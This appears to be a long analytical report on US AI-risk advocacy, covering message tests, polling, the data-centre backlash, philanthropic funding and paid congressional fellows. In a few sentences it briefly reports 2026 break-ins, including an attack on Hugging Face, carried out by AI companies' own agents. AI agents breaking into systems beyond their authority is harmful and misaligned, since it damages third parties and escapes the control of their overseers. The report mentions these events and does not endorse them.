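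On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 people in the United States through online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. It had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

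This technique is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Its advantage over a rating scale is that respondents can't give every message top marks. Researchers can turn the choices into scores in several ways, and the simplest is a count:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

A message would score +1 if everyone picked it as best whenever it appeared, and −1 if everyone picked it as worst. As a hypothetical example, suppose the same four messages appear together in 1,000 questions.

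| Message (invented figures) | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 400 | 100 | +0.30 |
| Children | 300 | 200 | +0.10 |
| Weapons | 50 | 150 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 250 | 550 | −0.30 |

The scores add up to zero because every question produces one best and one worst. They rank the messages against one another but don't measure how persuasive any of them is. The table could look the same whether the jobs message would get 30% of people to sign a petition or only 3%.

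An average can also hide a committed minority. The extinction message has the lowest score in the example, yet respondents picked it as best 250 times, five times as often as the weapons message. A campaign that needs a few thousand volunteers may care more about those choices than about the score.

In the real test, each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children varied least in score, so their wording seems to have mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and those about inequality and mental health scored badly. One unpopular message accounts for much of the mental-health result, a first-person line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real.

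The abstract of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* ranks existential risk last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The results don't divide neatly between the camps. Warnings about inequality, a central concern of the present-harms camp, did poorly. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction, which the catastrophic-risk camp also raises, did better, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The team's explanation is that people respond to harms they can picture in their own lives. That only roughly fits the results, because few Americans have personal experience of weapons of mass destruction, though many have seen images of them.

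Participants in the team's focus groups cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This worry doesn't meet Cobb and Elder's condition that people want the government to act, so children's safety may be the better campaign theme even though jobs scored higher.

The test is decent evidence that a campaign aimed at the average American should not open with extinction, but much weaker evidence about the unusual people who join campaigns. It ranks stated preferences and does not measure actions such as signing a petition or phoning a legislator. Advocates wrote the messages, and three sentences can't cover everything someone might say about extinction. The messages also weren't attributed to anyone, while the warnings of 2023 got attention largely because of who signed them.

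In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The foundation sorted them into 20 groups by their attitudes and looked for those both worried about AI and inclined to act.

One such group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", protest more than most people and worry mainly about their own jobs, as expected from the message test. Another, the "World Guardians", vote and sign petitions at high rates but feel fairly secure at work. They worry about society at large, and 57 per cent worry about AI making decisions in war. Advocates might recruit World Guardians with messages that the average respondent rejects.

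### Searches for extinction and for suicide

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction should be a weak theme. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They also engage less with information they can't relate to their own experience. The team concedes that it inferred these reasons from research in other fields and has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

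The team used Google Trends, which tracks the relative popularity of search terms, to see what people looked up from August 2021 to September 2025. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but remained very low even then. The British government's summit that November made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" rose with news of three deaths that reporters linked to chatbots: a man in Belgium in 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in Florida in 2024, and 16-year-old Adam Raine in California in 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably from near zero only with the news of Raine's death.

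The rise in August 2025 suggests a link between a particular harm and interest in policy. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the theme, because it sets a signed statement against a child's death, and only the death is a focusing event. The choice of search terms also matters, because a person frightened by the May 2023 statement might have typed a signatory's name or just "AI". As the team acknowledges, searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

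The team compares the problem to that of nuclear war, which the American television film *The Day After* depicted for a mass audience in 1983. It argues that the film could work because viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, warnings of extinction, though weak now, might have more effect on a public that had lived through a serious AI accident.

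### Stories in legislators' inboxes

Legislators are a smaller audience than voters, and some can put an issue on the formal agenda whether or not voters rank it highly. In a field experiment in late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023).

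Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Each version contained a story, expert information, or, as a control, only background on the think tank, and each presented AI as a matter of either economic and geopolitical competition or ethics. One story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face-recognition error, and another was about the rivalry between the United States and China. They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

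Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to matter. A later blog post, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), put the effect of stories at 30 per cent. These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on the starting point. If three offices in a hundred responded to the plain email, a 34 per cent increase would mean about four responded.

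Messages about competition and messages about ethics engaged legislators equally, regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, so the legislators who most need information may be the hardest for advocates to reach.

Random assignment and real behaviour make this stronger evidence about cause and effect than the message test. The experiment shows that a present harm to a named man could compete with economic arguments for a legislator's attention. No version concerned extinction, though, so it leaves open how a catastrophic warning would have done. It also doesn't show what happened after the click, and a staff member who follows a link may never mention it to the legislator. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when an email about AI was more of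 a novelty.

Whether the sender tells their own story may also matter. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes similar trials on substance use. Legislators clicked on a fact sheet significantly more often when the email included the sender's own experience or reasons for studying the subject. They opened and answered the email less often when the sender told somebody else's story. Robert Williams's story reached legislators through a think tank and still worked, so the finding doesn't apply straightforwardly to AI. But it gives advocates a reason to let bereaved parents write their own emails.

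Nobody seems to have rerun the message test in 2026 and measured what people did afterwards. A good version would show each person one randomly chosen warning and compare their behaviour with that of people who saw something irrelevant. *The As-If Machine* (2026) uses much of this design to study cuts to American science funding. Of its 1,007 participants, 333 spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI in which their own appointment with a specialist was 14 months away because of the cuts. Another 331 read a story about a girl whose cancer an experimental therapy had cured, and 343 wrote with the AI about irrelevant things such as meeting a celebrity. The main measures were how close the issue felt and what participants thought of the policy.

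According to the experiment's subtitle, such personalised stories "make distant policy risks feel close". If the same were true of AI, it would challenge Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion. Extinction might then have scored low because of how it was presented, and a warning set in the reader's own town and family could overcome that problem.

### How far salience rose in 2026

The research firm Blue Rose Research (2026) reported in January that AI had grown in importance to Americans over the previous year more than any other issue it tracked, but still ranked only 29th of 39. In March, the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared with the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40 and again found it rising fastest.

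The March ranking came from a MaxDiff question, so it has the same limitation as the message test. An issue can climb because people care more about it or because they care less about the others. AI rose fastest but still ranked far down the list.

By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI was influencing many more voters' decisions, at least through its data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. This question was very different from the one that put AI in 30th place, because voters could name as many major factors as they liked. Roughly nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When asked to pick the single most important issue, voters chose the economy first and the state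 of democracy second.

AI's importance to voters rose from very low to a level that candidates had to take into account, but it remained well below that of the cost of living.

Concern about jobs grew too. Napolitan News Service (2025) found in December 2025 that 77 per cent of registered voters worried that AI would take American workers' jobs, up seven points since July. The increase is probably real, since the poll's margin of error was 3.1 points and the margin on the difference between two such polls is about 4.4. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by March seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Yet only 28 per cent of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents worried about their own job or hours. Many people apparently see AI as a threat to other workers, which may be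 why widespread worry about jobs has not produced much of a movement.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that people who expected AI to harm children's safety online outnumbered those who expected it to help by 50 percentage points. The gap was 46 points for jobs and widest, at 63 points, for privacy and data security, a theme that Trippenbach and colleagues had left out of their test. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected AI to help than to harm. But these expectations had hardly changed since the spring, so they can't easily explain a rise in salience between the spring and the summer.

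### The backlash against data centres

Companies have been building very large data centres to train and run AI systems. The centres use a lot of electricity and often water, and neighbours can see them.

The backlash against data centres grew quickly. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) credited the issue with helping Democrats in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in the state elections of November 2025. That was a journalist's interpretation, and it may have overstated public awareness. *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) reported on a survey taken a month later by the Democratic-aligned Navigator Research, in which most Americans had heard little or nothing about data centres. In March 2026, *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (Boudreau, 2026) found that people in politically competitive areas blamed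 utilities and heavy users of power, including data centres, for their rising energy bills.

The best measurement comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same questions twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose 12 points from 49 per cent, while views on regulating AI and on its effects on the country barely moved.

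By late August, opposition to data centres had transformed the midterm campaign, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). In November, majorities in urban, suburban and rural areas told CBS News that they didn't want a data centre in their community. Voters approved most of the local measures to restrict data centres, and 21 of those approved were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). The institute, which is libertarian and wary of regulation, notes that these ranged from bans to zoning rules and requirements for official approval.

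Data centres have many of the features that Carpenter's gatekeepers look for in a cause. The victims are households with rising bills, the company's name is on the planning application, and a council can refuse permission. Residents may also be able to vote on a local data centre through a ballot measure, while they have few opportunities to vote on AI in general.

It is less clear that these voters were expressing a view about AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* argues that data centres have become a proxy for larger grievances, including inequality and the closeness of technology billionaires to political leaders. The Annenberg surveys recorded a steep rise in opposition to data centres with almost no change in attitudes to AI itself. But CBS News found that those who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose data centres, while those who thought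 it would help society were more open to them. The Annenberg and CBS findings can both be true if the local dispute gave people who already distrusted AI something specific to oppose, while high bills brought in others who had no strong view of AI.

The timing also suggests that data centres explain only part of AI's rise as an issue. By January 2026, Blue Rose Research had found that AI had been growing in importance for a year, but most people still knew little about data centres. Worry about jobs had been growing over those months, and Adam Raine's death had been in the news since August. Concerns about jobs and children are therefore more likely to explain the first part of the rise, and data centres the part between March and November.

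The effect of fear of catastrophe is harder to determine. Alarming news in 2026, from the break-ins by companies' own AI agents to Amodei's call to slow the pace of development, may well have raised both this fear and the importance voters gave to AI, but the polls can't separate its effect from the other causes. YouGov's 77 per cent comes from a single poll taken before these events. The second Annenberg survey closed on 19 July, days after the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI disclosed its part in it, so its steady results can't show how people reacted to that news. A voter who tells an exit poll that data centres mattered may be thinking of her electricity bill, her son's job prospects or the end of the world, and the question doesn't distinguish between them. To do so, pollsters would have to ask the same people about each fear repeatedly and see which one changed before AI became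 more important to them. Even then, one fear might affect another. Whether talk of extinction lowers concern about present harms is a separate dispute with its own experiments.

How voters act on the issue also depends on whom they can vote for. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) observed in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan. Public opinion has been partly bipartisan too, with 53 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats in the first Annenberg survey thinking the government had done too little. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll opposed a data centre in their own area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

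## How the argument from catastrophe raises money

When Trippenbach and colleagues asked ordinary Americans which warnings would move them to act, warnings of extinction did badly. But organisations that depend on grants need to convince far fewer people. A small number of wealthy donors, advised by their staff, fund most of the work on preventing an AI catastrophe, and many of them choose causes by a method that gives great weight to enormous dangers.

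### Comparing causes by expected value

Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose followers use evidence and calculation to decide where a donation will do the most good. They often compare causes by expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. For a gift that makes a catastrophe less likely, the calculation has two steps:

expected lives saved = people at risk × reduction in the probability of catastrophe

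cost per life = size of the gift ÷ expected lives saved

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to an AI research group, and the group's work cuts the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million. With these invented figures, the gift saves 8,000 expected lives at $1,250 each. Suppose also that the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, which is close to common estimates.

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
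|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $125,000 |

If the AI gift cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, it does four times as much good as the gift to the health charity. If the cut is a hundred times smaller, the health charity gift does 25 times as much good as the AI gift. The result therefore depends on the size of the cut, shown in the first column.

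A donor can get that figure only by multiplying guesses. One donor might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and think that $10 billion of work would remove a hundredth of that chance and that $10 million pays for a thousandth of the work. The $10 million would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. Another donor might put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and expect the same work to remove only a thousandth of it, which gives a reduction of one in 100 million. Informed people disagree by at least this much, and no experiment can show who is right.

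Campos and Schiff explain why grantmakers can't learn much from experience. Extinction could happen only once, so there are no past cases to study. If no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whether a particular grant helped to prevent it. Grantmakers therefore rely on indirect signs of progress, and which signs they trust depends on how they expect AI to develop. Environmental donors are better off because they can count animals or measure carbon dioxide.

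When effective altruists estimate what a gift achieves, they also try to subtract what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who wins a grant to work on a problem that ten other teams are studying. If the other teams would have found her results anyway, the grant achieved little. The correction is sensible, but it requires estimating another quantity that nobody can observe.

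A grant could even raise the risk of catastrophe, because some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. An increase of one in a million would mean 8,000 more expected deaths. Donors take this possibility seriously. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the catastrophic-risk camp, closed one of its main programmes partly because its leaders could no longer tell whether it had done good or harm. The camp has long quarrelled for the same reason over a grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, the camp's largest funder.

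One donor's published reasoning from 2024 shows how much these decisions depend on judgement. The donor had favoured animal welfare for years and disliked the subject of extinction, but concluded that the argument for working to prevent it was stronger. In the donor's rough model, donations to AI policy were about three times as valuable as donations to technical research. Somewhat more pessimistic assumptions raised the ratio above 1,000, and optimistic ones lowered it below one. The donor admitted choosing policy before building the model, and said they would have changed the model if it had given a contrary result. Such candour is unusual, but many people probably use these calculations in the same way.

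Critics object that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe look more precise than they are. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes its title from the slang for such an estimate. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental collapse, and they say they have no special expertise in AI. They want people to examine how each supposed catastrophe would happen and the assumptions behind the numbers. They expect the remedies to turn out less sweeping than either alarmed advocates or their critics think.

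Defenders of expected value can reply that donors still have to choose, even if they refuse to estimate. Somebody who gives to a malaria charity instead has, in effect, assumed that the AI gift would achieve less. Defenders can also point out that the tiny number in the example is the effect of one gift, while many of them think the danger itself is quite large. This is a good answer to people who accuse them of worrying about one-in-a-million events.

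It is less persuasive once donors count people who have not been born. Including everyone who might live in future centuries can raise the stakes so much that even the bottom row of the table looks like good value. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger can get anyone to hand over their wallet by promising a large enough reward, however unlikely the story. Some donors accept the conclusion, and others limit how much of their giving rests on such arguments.

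### The growth of funding for catastrophic risk

Before 2015 the money was modest. Campos and Schiff describe a small group of private donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, the main supporter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave the institute $1 million at about the same time, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

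Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the couple, began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and soon became the field's main grantmaker. By 2023 it had given $330 million. Campos and Schiff write that the money paid for conferences, academic work and the training of young researchers, kept older institutes going and created new ones. Advocates already had organisations and trained staff when reporters and officials suddenly took an interest in them in the spring of 2023.

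Other large sums came from cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute coins that the institute valued at about $665 million. That was twice what Open Philanthropy's AI programme had given by 2023. Buterin worries about AI, but chance had a lot to do with the size of the gift. The makers of a joke currency called Shiba Inu had sent him the coins without being asked, and the coins' price had risen sharply.

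FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, set up a charitable fund in February 2022. By September it had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

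Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its spending on technical safety research, security and building up the field:

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion |

In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025 and more than Open Philanthropy's AI programme had given in its first seven years. Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

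80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that itself depends on grants, warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that the total amount of philanthropic funding is hard to know. Much private giving never appears on a public list. 80,000 Hours also says that grants fund most of the organisations on its job board.

Most of the known money pays for research. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025, estimated that between 1 and 15 per cent of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, with a best guess of about $20 million a year. The estimate relied on publicly listed grants and one informed opinion, so it is very rough. But treating Coefficient Giving's billion as a lobbying budget would badly overstate how much the camp can spend on influencing legislators.

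### What present-harms groups received

Much of the present-harms camp's money comes from long-established foundations whose staff don't usually rank causes by expected deaths. The Ford Foundation, for instance, works mainly on inequality, and it cares about AI because of how employers, police forces and landlords use the technology. Such foundations can make grants without estimating the probability of a global catastrophe, and their grants are meant to help people who are already alive.

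The amounts are much smaller. In publicly listed grants from 2019 to 2023, the Ford and MacArthur foundations together awarded about $2.8 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $3.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was about 27 times those two totals combined. The lists may not be complete, and other foundations also support both groups.

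Foundations gave more after AI became prominent. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, democracy and workers, but did not say how quickly they would spend it. In October 2025 another group of ten, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme.

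Spread evenly, Humanity AI comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. The two figures cover different things, and Humanity AI's overstates the money for the present-harms camp because it includes support for education and the arts. However, foundations also pay for a lot of relevant work under headings such as civil rights or labour, and nobody counts those grants in a total for AI. Pledges can also include money that a foundation would have given anyway.

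The gap in spending on influencing government agendas may be narrower than the gap between these totals. If only a few per cent of the catastrophic-risk camp's money goes to advocacy, a civil-rights organisation with an established lobbying office may match much of that spending without receiving any grant that mentions AI.

### Whether the argument raised the money

No published study appears to isolate how much catastrophic-risk framing adds to donations. The message test of October 2025 can't settle this because its respondents were not wealthy donors. Campos and Schiff's history shows that effective altruism spread among the donors and that their giving grew, but it can't show how much they would have given if they had heard only about bias or unemployment.

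Some of the evidence suggests that the argument itself persuades donors. Open Philanthropy began its AI programme six years before ChatGPT, when few voters or politicians were interested in the subject, so it wasn't following the news. Forbes India traces Tuna and Moskovitz's early attention to AI to their embrace of effective altruism. The donor who gave up a long-held preference for animal welfare clearly followed the reasoning against their own inclination.

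But global health has received the largest share of the couple's money, according to Forbes India, which is not what a strict reading of the table's first row would suggest. Tuna's own reason for worrying about AI is also one that someone who thought extinction very unlikely could accept. She compares AI with nuclear power, where early accidents in the United States led to rules that stalled the industry for decades. She argues that more thoughtful regulation could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation.

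The recent growth has several other plausible causes. Coefficient Giving points to rapid technical progress, the soaring revenue of AI companies and its staff's own use of AI, all of which have made powerful AI seem closer. It also expects new donors and wants organisations ready for their money. Moskovitz has also become richer, so he could give more without any change in his views.

A proper test would show people who are about to make large donations one randomly chosen argument each for funding AI work, then record how much they gave. Few such people exist, and their advisers would be unlikely to allow it. A test on small donors would be feasible but would reveal little about a field that depends on a few large ones.

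### Dependence on a few fortunes

*ai safety funder bulletin*, a list posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, suggests that few funders matter. These are the five with the highest giving in its projections for that year.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker that Tuna and Moskovitz mainly fund | $400 million | $1 billion |
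| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |

Many of the figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice. The bulletin lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, more than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, perhaps because the two figures cover different grants. The list also leaves out the Future of Life Institute. Still, Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three-quarters of the listed money in 2025 and a little over half of the bulletin's projected total for 2026.

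Coefficient Giving has itself been looking for more donors. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger reported that it directed over $200 million in 2025 from sources other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, more than double the year before. Total giving across all its causes was around $1 billion, so roughly four-fifths came from the couple.

Effective altruists had already seen with FTX how dangerous it is to depend on one funder. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that they have learned not to rely too heavily on any one source. New donors are now appearing, but many are getting rich from the same industry, AI.

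Anthropic listed its shares in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would list, and that she could not verify Coefficient Giving's calculations.

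Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Charities for the world's poor and for animals are seeking donations from the same people. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research helped to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. They moved that stake, which Forbes India put at about $500 million in late 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle to avoid profiting personally and to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest.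 That removes one personal motive, but the money available for future grants may still rise and fall with Anthropic's valuation.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One had asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which put the chance at 10 per cent. That person thought the figure was, if anything, too low. It comes from a conversation among a few insiders, so it is weak evidence, but the funders' exposure is clearer. An 80 per cent fall would cut the Anthropic founders' $112 billion to about $22 billion, and Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

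One of the people Chen consulted suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because funding would be much less useful if AI had stalled. That is true if share prices fall because progress stops. But they can also collapse because of debt or competition while the technology keeps improving, and safety organisations would then lose money they still needed.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

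The Center for AI Policy, in Washington, lobbied Congress for stronger laws against catastrophic risks. It spoke openly about catastrophe, while some other groups led with subjects legislators found easier to accept. Its model bill would have created a licensing system with evaluations by independent auditors, reformed liability, and given the government emergency powers. In 2025, after about two years, the center ran out of money and closed.

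The fullest explanations come from the center's former staff, who naturally wanted others to think the work had been worth funding. But one former employee concedes that nobody knows what the center achieved, and lists serious mistakes: it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The employee had expected to write mainly about funders' hostility to advocacy, but several people who knew the funders blamed the center's own failings, and the employee came to give those more weight.

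The employee still thinks that funders set too high a standard for advocacy. According to the employee, funders mainly worried that a weak group might use up legislators' limited time and leave less for a better one, and that advocacy could backfire by making AI a partisan issue or locking in a badly designed law. The employee took the second worry seriously but doubted the first, since a legislator who attends one event on AI may become more willing to attend another.

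Former staff also blame the funders' habits and backgrounds. By their count, the main funders employed four times as many academic researchers as experts in advocacy, and the field had at least three people researching AI policy for every one promoting it to officials. The center's executive director complained that funders made decisions without the written scoring criteria that might have exposed a preference for familiar kinds of work. American tax law is also an obstacle, because donors can't deduct gifts to organisations it classes as primarily engaged in advocacy, and many foundations can't give to them at all.

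No major funder seems to have explained publicly why it turned the center down. Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in another discussion that a shortage of grantmakers had limited that programme. He added that when his team looked for good projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few ready to fund. Similar constraints may have affected advocacy, but he wasn't writing about the center.

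The record doesn't show that funders rejected all advocacy. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the center, and Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to another Washington group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also works on present harms. Funders may have disliked the center's blunt message, its ambitious bill or the way it was run. Separating these explanations would require knowing how the same funders treated a well-run organisation with the same message.

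Whatever the reason, the closure removed a proposal as well as an organisation. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group still working on a detailed legal framework as ambitious as this one. In Kingdon's terms, a few grantmakers' decision had left fewer proposals in the policy stream, and a legislator looking for such a bill after the break-ins of 2026 would have had one fewer group to ask.

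A funder can decide whether an organisation exists, which is a different power from the gatekeeping that Carpenter described. Human Rights Watch, for example, helped the campaign against autonomous weapons mainly by lending it a famous name. Coefficient Giving now regards creating organisations as part of its job, and in 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start them. A typical grant needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute to draw leading mathematicians into safety research.

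More money won't necessarily produce more variety. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are able to use the coming wealth, that most of them think about tactics in much the same way, and that they have every incentive to protect their own positions. New donors would have to either keep their money or overload those few groups, which could provoke a backlash. Leicht wants donors to build a wider range of organisations first. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so he will have considerable influence over which new organisations get started.

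## How donors' money reaches officials, and whose interests it serves

Donors worried about an AI catastrophe have paid for four ways to reach officials in Washington: salaries for specialists who work inside government offices, research at think tanks that officials already consult, draft text for officials who are writing a rule, and lobbying. Lobbying is the easiest to track, because US law requires lobbyists to register and report their spending. The other three probably matter more for these donors, who seem to put only a small share of their money into direct advocacy.

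Critics object that a few donors have too much say over which dangers officials worry about. Many also say that fear of catastrophe benefits the largest AI companies. The biggest donor to the camp that warns of catastrophe has held shares in one of them. The two charges need separate evidence, because a donor can influence officials without trying to help a company, even if a company profits from the resulting rules.

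### Paid fellows in government offices

Members of Congress have small staffs with little technical training, so their offices usually welcome a specialist whose salary someone else pays. In a 2021 call for applications, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) noted that TechCongress, an older programme that places such specialists, had received seven offers for every fellow it selected in 2020.

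Open Philanthropy invited applications for its own fellowship in AI and biotechnology policy. Applicants didn't need government experience. The foundation would train them, help them find a place in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, and fund them to work there full-time, usually for a year. Fellows in Congress could expect to prepare for hearings and draft legislation. Open Philanthropy said publicly that managing the long-term effects of such technologies was one of its top priorities, and that it wanted people interested in those effects.

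The programme then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, under Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months. In October 2023 Politico reported on where the institute's fellows had gone, and Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, develop AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

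Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest. Critics also feared that attention to long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would restrain companies sooner. Lazzaro called the influence covert. That seems unfair, because Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship two years earlier and Horizon lists its fellows on its website. Still, a voter who phoned Blumenthal's office about AI would have had no particular reason to know who was paying the person advising the senator.

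Zwetsloot answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts choose the work, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Some fellows worked on present harms, such as by auditing AI tools for equity. He added that former employees of AI companies were sometimes quite critical of those companies. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, far below what a company would pay, partly because Horizon wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

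His answers address whether donors instruct fellows, but a donor who chooses the right people doesn't need to instruct them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) notes that donors to think tanks often support people who already agree with them. Effective altruism's job board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "global catastrophic risks", so someone who finds the fellowship there has probably already met the argument from expected value.

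Horizon's finances also make its independence hard to judge. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, shows about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave $11.8 million of it. Most of the rest came through intermediaries such as the National Philanthropic Trust, which manage charitable accounts for donors and don't have to disclose which donor made a grant. It is therefore unclear whether any of that money came from the same couple.

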